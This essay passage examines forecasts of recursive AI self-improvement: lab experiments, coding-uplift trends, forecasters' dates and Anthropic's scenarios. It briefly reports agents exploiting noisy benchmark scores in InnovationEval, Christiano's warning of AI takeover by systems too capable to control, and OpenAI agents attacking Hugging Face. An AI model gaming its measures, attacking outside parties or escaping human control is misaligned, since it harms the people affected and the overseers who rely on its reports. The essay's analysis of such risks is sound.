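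Two years on, the best evidence for Amodei's view comes from early research. Lila went from design to tests in monkeys in six months, when such work usually takes years, and the Ginkgo project shows that a general-purpose model can help run a large experimental programme. Neither is much evidence about trials in people. OpenAI's average of 10 to 15 years doesn't show whether Amodei is right either, because most drugs approved by January 2026 began development before such models existed. If AI has sped up the whole process, the effect won't appear in approval dates for several more years.

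### How experiments could improve AI itself

Physical experiments could also speed up AI development by providing training data or by leading to better chips, more energy or more capable robots. Data is the most direct route. *LILA's ADVANCED AI* describes using experimental results as rewards for training Lila's model, just as a proof checker provides rewards in mathematics. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Periodic Labs also plans to improve its models with its own experimental data. If such training made a model better at choosing experiments in general, each experiment would help with later ones. A model that learned only about mRNA would be better at biology, but not necessarily at improving AI.

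For chips, the feedback is easier to see but slower. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that OpenAI has used AI to improve chip designs by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power use, performance and area. If a company could turn all of that improvement into additional computing power, the gain would equal about five weeks of software progress at the rate Eth and Davidson estimated, with efficiency doubling every six months. The chips would take months to manufacture. But if AI research does need more large experiments, they would add computing power that better software can't easily replace.

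AI is also beginning to test electronics. Huxiu describes JARVIS, an agent that completed a closed-loop experiment on a filter for 60 Hz signals, the frequency of American mains electricity. Its first version reduced the unwanted signal by 50.6 decibels, or about 340-fold in voltage. That is useful engineering, but a filter is much simpler than an AI chip.

Gains from energy research would probably take longest to arrive. A better battery or superconductor could eventually make it cheaper to power data centres, but it would first have to pass ageing tests, and companies would then have to manufacture and install it. The A-Lab already tests battery materials, and faster screening of them could matter a great deal in the long run.

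Robots could affect all of these. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, expects the real leap in intelligence to come when robots can build more robots and operate the machines that people use. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), he calls self-improving hardware the ultimate way to scale up AI. How fast this could happen depends on how long robots take to build more robots. If the robot workforce could double every year, along with the factories and mines it needs, there would be about a thousand times as many robots after ten years. If each doubling took five years, there would be four times as many.

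Robot learning is still far from that. LabApprentice improved on real equipment, but Xu, Jia and colleagues describe three other recent robot systems that improved themselves in simulation. They also mention a robot that took 2 hours and 40 minutes to open an incubator door the first time and 3.5 minutes the next, but nobody had tested whether the saved program worked when the setting changed.

Checking an experiment's results may be as hard as doing the physical work. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that verification is the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. The dispute over the A-Lab supports Yang's point, because the robots had made the powders and the difficulty was in identifying them.

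### How to tell whether the loop is speeding up

To test whether AI is speeding up experiments, laboratories could repeat a fixed set of them each year with the same budget, and report how long each round took, how many hours people worked and how many findings another laboratory confirmed. The number of samples per day would be weak evidence, since a company can raise it by buying more robots. To measure the value of choosing experiments better, laboratories could let an older model, a newer one and a simple search program use the same robots. In the protein project, this comparison would have separated GPT-5's contribution from those of the staff and the equipment.

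To show that physical experiments were speeding up AI, researchers would also have to follow an improvement through the whole loop, from AI to better hardware and back to better AI. A chip company could record the time from first design to working chips in a data centre over several generations, and test how much the newer chips helped AI design the next generation. Robot makers could count the human hours needed to build and install each new generation of robots. If AI kept designing better chips but each generation still took as long to reach a data centre, the loop would be producing gains without getting faster.

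## When forecasters expect the loop to close

Forecasters often give a single date for three different events: the arrival of an automated AI researcher, acceleration (when AI research makes AI progress faster and faster), and expert skill in every field. In some fields, such as medicine and management, much of the data can come only from real work or physical experiments.

Automating AI research might not lead to continuing acceleration or to AI that can learn most other jobs. If chips limit experiments or good ideas run out quickly, a company could get only a one-time speed-up from automating its research. Reed expects acceleration to stay within programming, mathematics and AI research, where results come back quickly. Even if Davidson is right that a good learning algorithm would carry over to most jobs, companies would still need time to collect the missing records, and some physical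 experiments would still take years.

These uncertainties multiply. As an invented example, suppose there is a 60% chance of an automated researcher by the end of 2028, a 50% chance that it leads to sharp acceleration, and, if it does, a 60% chance that AI quickly learns jobs unlike its own. The chance of all three is only 18%. Two people could agree on the chance of an automated researcher and still disagree widely about superintelligence. Forethought's probabilities of an explosion don't include a date, because they apply only once AI has taken over research.

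### Who expects what

The term "automated researcher" has several definitions. OpenAI aims to build one by March 2028 that works under human supervision. In September 2026 it said it had reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would also set its own research questions, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark uses a higher standard, under which the model must fully train its successor. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, starts with an easier milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming.

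Forecasts of expert skill also differ in what they cover. According to Zhang's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, counts only work done on a computer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo compared their forecasts for AI that surpasses every human expert. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who recently joined OpenAI's board, focuses on AI powerful enough to overthrow a government.

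| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Does it assume learning from the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | Target: automated AI researcher by March 2028 | No |
| Clark | May 2026 | Model that fully trains its successor by the end of 2028: over 60% | No |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder: median mid-2030 | No |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder: median mid-2028 | No |
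| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research in 2027: slightly over 50%. AI better than any human expert before 2029: over 50% | Not until AI has automated research |
| Schulman | September 2026 | AI better than top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years | Leaves out physical work |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Not until AI has automated research |
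| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down: about 1 in 3. High risk of an AI takeover within three years | Not for training |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert before 2029: about 20%. Full automation: median 2040 | Not in the fast case |

None of these forecasters thinks AI must learn from the world before it can automate research. Those who expect AI to reach expert skill quickly assume that automated researchers will then find a much better way for AI to learn, so their forecasts depend on an argument like Davidson's.

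### Trends in coding

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast mainly on trends in coding. One is the length of software tasks that AI systems succeed at 50% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Anthropic notes that this length rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. It now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

Small changes in such a trend can shift a forecast considerably. In January 2026, the group expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had decided that task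 length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. If ten doublings remain, that change brings the date forward by 10 to 15 months. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also reduced the length of the tasks he thinks an automated coder must handle from three years of a person's work to one, which brings his forecast forward by about another six months.

In August, the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest version assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. If U is today's uplift, the wait in months is

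5 × log₂(19 / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that U is 2, which gives a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. But U is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey was 4. The wait would be 13 months if U is 4 and 33 months if U is 1.2, so the date could be anywhere from September 2027 to May 2029.

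A third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue to the level the group would expect a company with an automated coder to reach. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and two of the methods measure only coding.

In the group's growth model, what happens after coding is automated depends especially on how quickly AI improves at research taste. In a discussion published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland explains that using his value for this speed instead of Kokotajlo's lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. The August version of the model also counts the time needed to train each new system, which makes the fastest outcomes less likely. It has no separate limit for data, and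 Lifland guesses that adding one would make the forecast dates a little later.

Kokotajlo has kept revising his forecast. Earlier in 2026, Rodriguez and Cox reported that his median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, but by November he thought it slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that such revisions can be large partly because a forecaster who finds AI more useful than expected should conclude both that the milestone is closer and that research is moving towards it faster.

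### Erdil's doubts about the growth model

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether better software alone can sustain rapid progress. In the debate, Erdil put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, meaning perhaps ten years of progress in six months, at 10–20% over the next three years, because he finds the evidence for it too weak. His median of 2040 for full automation is therefore based mostly on scenarios in which AI improves without such an explosion.

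Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as poor sample efficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated research. AI systems would then learn quickly from all kinds of experience. He may be right, but nobody has shown that automated researchers can find a learning algorithm that makes this possible. Data on coding speed can make his date for automated research more convincing, but they provide little evidence about this later step.

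### Patel's argument from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel now thinks AI could match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he had argued that models would need to learn on the job.

Progress in mathematics did most to persuade Patel. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel accepts that AI has shown little sign of asking deep new questions in mathematics, but the system solved the problem without that ability.

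Patel thinks the same strength would be worth even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a long list of proved conjectures is only part of what they need. An AI company mostly cares whether a new training method works. Patel adds that many advances in AI combine existing ideas. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because its main ingredients already existed.

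This is a good argument that research taste matters less for AI research than many people assume. The comparison is weaker for checking results, because testing a training method takes chips and its score varies by chance, which the agents in InnovationEval exploited.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in defining a measure that models can't exploit. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Like Davidson, Patel also expects a good learning algorithm to work on many kinds of task. A video game would be a useful test of sample efficiency, but it gives feedback within seconds, so a model could become very good at learning games and still learn slowly from a business whose results take a year.

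Patel distinguishes research skill from general skill. He says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do the work of his video editor. He forecasts that narrow skill at AI research will produce as much progress in one year as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that broader abilities will follow.

### Forecasts that rest on judgement

Christiano bases his forecast on a general judgement about the pace of automation. In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano's reasoning that AI is already doing more of the work of AI development, which could quickly increase the amount and quality of research labour. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that he warned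 an audience in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

That warning doesn't require AI to be an expert in every field. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to control. It might need to be extremely good at hacking, planning and persuasion, but not at nursing or running a factory. A takeover could therefore come before AI had learned most jobs.

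Clark bases his forecast on the overall trend, which he expects to speed up if it changes at all. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called an "internal goal". Companies choose targets partly to direct their own work, so it would be a mistake to treat the date as OpenAI's median forecast.

Experts who expect rapid progress also name reasons why it might not happen. In September, Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, spoke to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. All three thought AI could plausibly make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years. According to Zhang's summary, they gave different answers when asked what would explain why no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. Millidge suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark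 but never close the gap between simulation and reality. O'Neill thought progress might require a new kind of learning system that existing AI couldn't invent. Schulman said that new models impress people at first and then begin to seem dull, and that this cycle might repeat more often than expected because models lack judgement.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic described three possible futures in June 2026, without giving dates:

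- **Progress stalls.** Research judgement might not come from more data and compute, so companies might need a new idea to replace the Transformer. Chips or electricity could also run short. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because every ability it can measure is still improving along the same curve.
- **AI does most of the work, but people direct it.** Anthropic says its evidence points towards this future, since Claude can already carry out well-specified experiments but is worse at choosing goals. By Amdahl's law, human review and other slow steps would limit the pace.
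- **AI systems build their own successors.** Research taste may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Compute and the efficiency of algorithms would then set the pace.

Anthropic's reason for doubting a stall is fairly weak, because growth that eventually levels off can look exponential until shortly before it slows. The abilities Anthropic can measure also tend to be those with quick feedback, so a stall in slower fields might not show up in its measurements. Even in the fastest scenario, Anthropic says self-improvement wouldn't immediately change how industry works, though it expects research skills to carry over to other sciences and thinks robotics might soon follow.

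Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see its progress. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company published the scenarios days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that AI-written code shows the technology is helpful but isn't "a great leap". METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled makes the company's account more credible, but doesn't show which scenario will follow.

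### Why a median date can mislead

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* explains why such forecasts are so uncertain. It estimates that each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by about ten a year. But nobody knows whether each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount of ability or multiplies it. Self-improvement could make growth much faster until some obstacle slowed it, and the report says it is unknown at what point that would happen.

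Small errors in a growth rate soon become large. After four years, effective computing power would be 625 times as large if it grew fivefold a year, and 160,000 times as large if it grew twentyfold. *From AGI to ASI* considers both continued acceleration and a slowdown by 2030 possible, and warns that with uncertainty like this, an average or median forecast may not help much with decisions. For example, someone who heard only "2040" from Erdil's forecast would miss the one-in-five chance he gives to a date before 2029.

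### The forecasting record

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July.

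*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The August update from the AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The technical predictions held up better than some of those about people and governments. By mid-2026, China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and a survey had not found the expected rise in public attention to AI, which the group calls its biggest error. These misses fit the view that institutions change more slowly than software, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

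The benchmark errors in this record are of limited help in forecasting slower fields, because mathematics gives models quick, exact feedback. Revenue is better evidence of practical value, since customers have to find a system worth paying for, but it can grow very quickly from a few uses. Claude Code alone was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. Neither measure shows whether AI can choose a drug that will pass its trials or manage a company well for ten years, and 18 months is too short to find out.

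The record is therefore a good reason to move forecast dates earlier for an automated researcher, but a much weaker reason to do so for AI with expert skill in every field. It is still some reason, because people who underestimated AI in mathematics may also be underestimating it in medicine.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

Kokotajlo's forecast can be tested first. If AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, an uplift of 2, and the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months, AI should make them about ten times as fast by the end of 2027. An uplift closer to 4 would mean the trend had slowed, and he should push his dates later. If a company instead fully automated its research in 2027, Erdil and Lifland should both expect superintelligence sooner, and sooner still if progress kept accelerating without more chips.

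A year without superintelligence would be weaker evidence against Christiano's forecast. Someone who had given equal weight to his one-in-three chance and to a sceptic's 5% should afterwards favour the sceptic by only 59% to 41%. How much people still contribute to AI research would be more informative. If agents at the leading companies still needed constant correction in late 2027, Christiano should lower his estimate for the following year.

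Erdil predicts that by 2027, AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store. How a system learns these skills would matter more than the skills themselves. If it mastered unfamiliar games after a few hours of play and new household tasks after a few demonstrations, AI would have become much better at learning from experience, and Erdil should raise his 20%. He would have little reason to change that estimate if developers had to train the system separately for each game and task.

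One early sign of whether OpenAI will reach its target of an automated researcher by March 2028 is how often agents complete four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. The rate was 35% in October 2026. If it were still below half at the end of 2027, OpenAI would look unlikely to meet the target. Success would be easier to judge if OpenAI named a project in which the system had chosen the question, run the experiments and produced a method good enough for a main training run. Clark's forecast is more demanding because it requires a successor to be trained by the end of 2028 without people choosing the direction or repairing failures.

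Patel should become more confident if AI systems can reliably match new human discoveries in tests like InnovationEval by 2028. If they kept solving famous mathematics problems but failed those tests, his comparison between the two fields would look much weaker. He has also proposed a simple test of broader skill, in which a system joins his staff, learns from a few weeks of corrections and edits videos as well as his current editor. Passing it would be good evidence that progress in AI research was carrying over to other work.

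Companies may also decide to slow down. The AI Futures Project based its dates on development going as fast as is technically possible, and Christiano based his one-year estimate on nobody slowing down. But OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in July 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on his blog that he expects and hopes for more voluntary slowdowns. Anyone scoring these forecasts in 2028 will need to know how long companies deliberately held back, because a missed date could mean that AI was harder to improve than expected or that its developers chose to wait.
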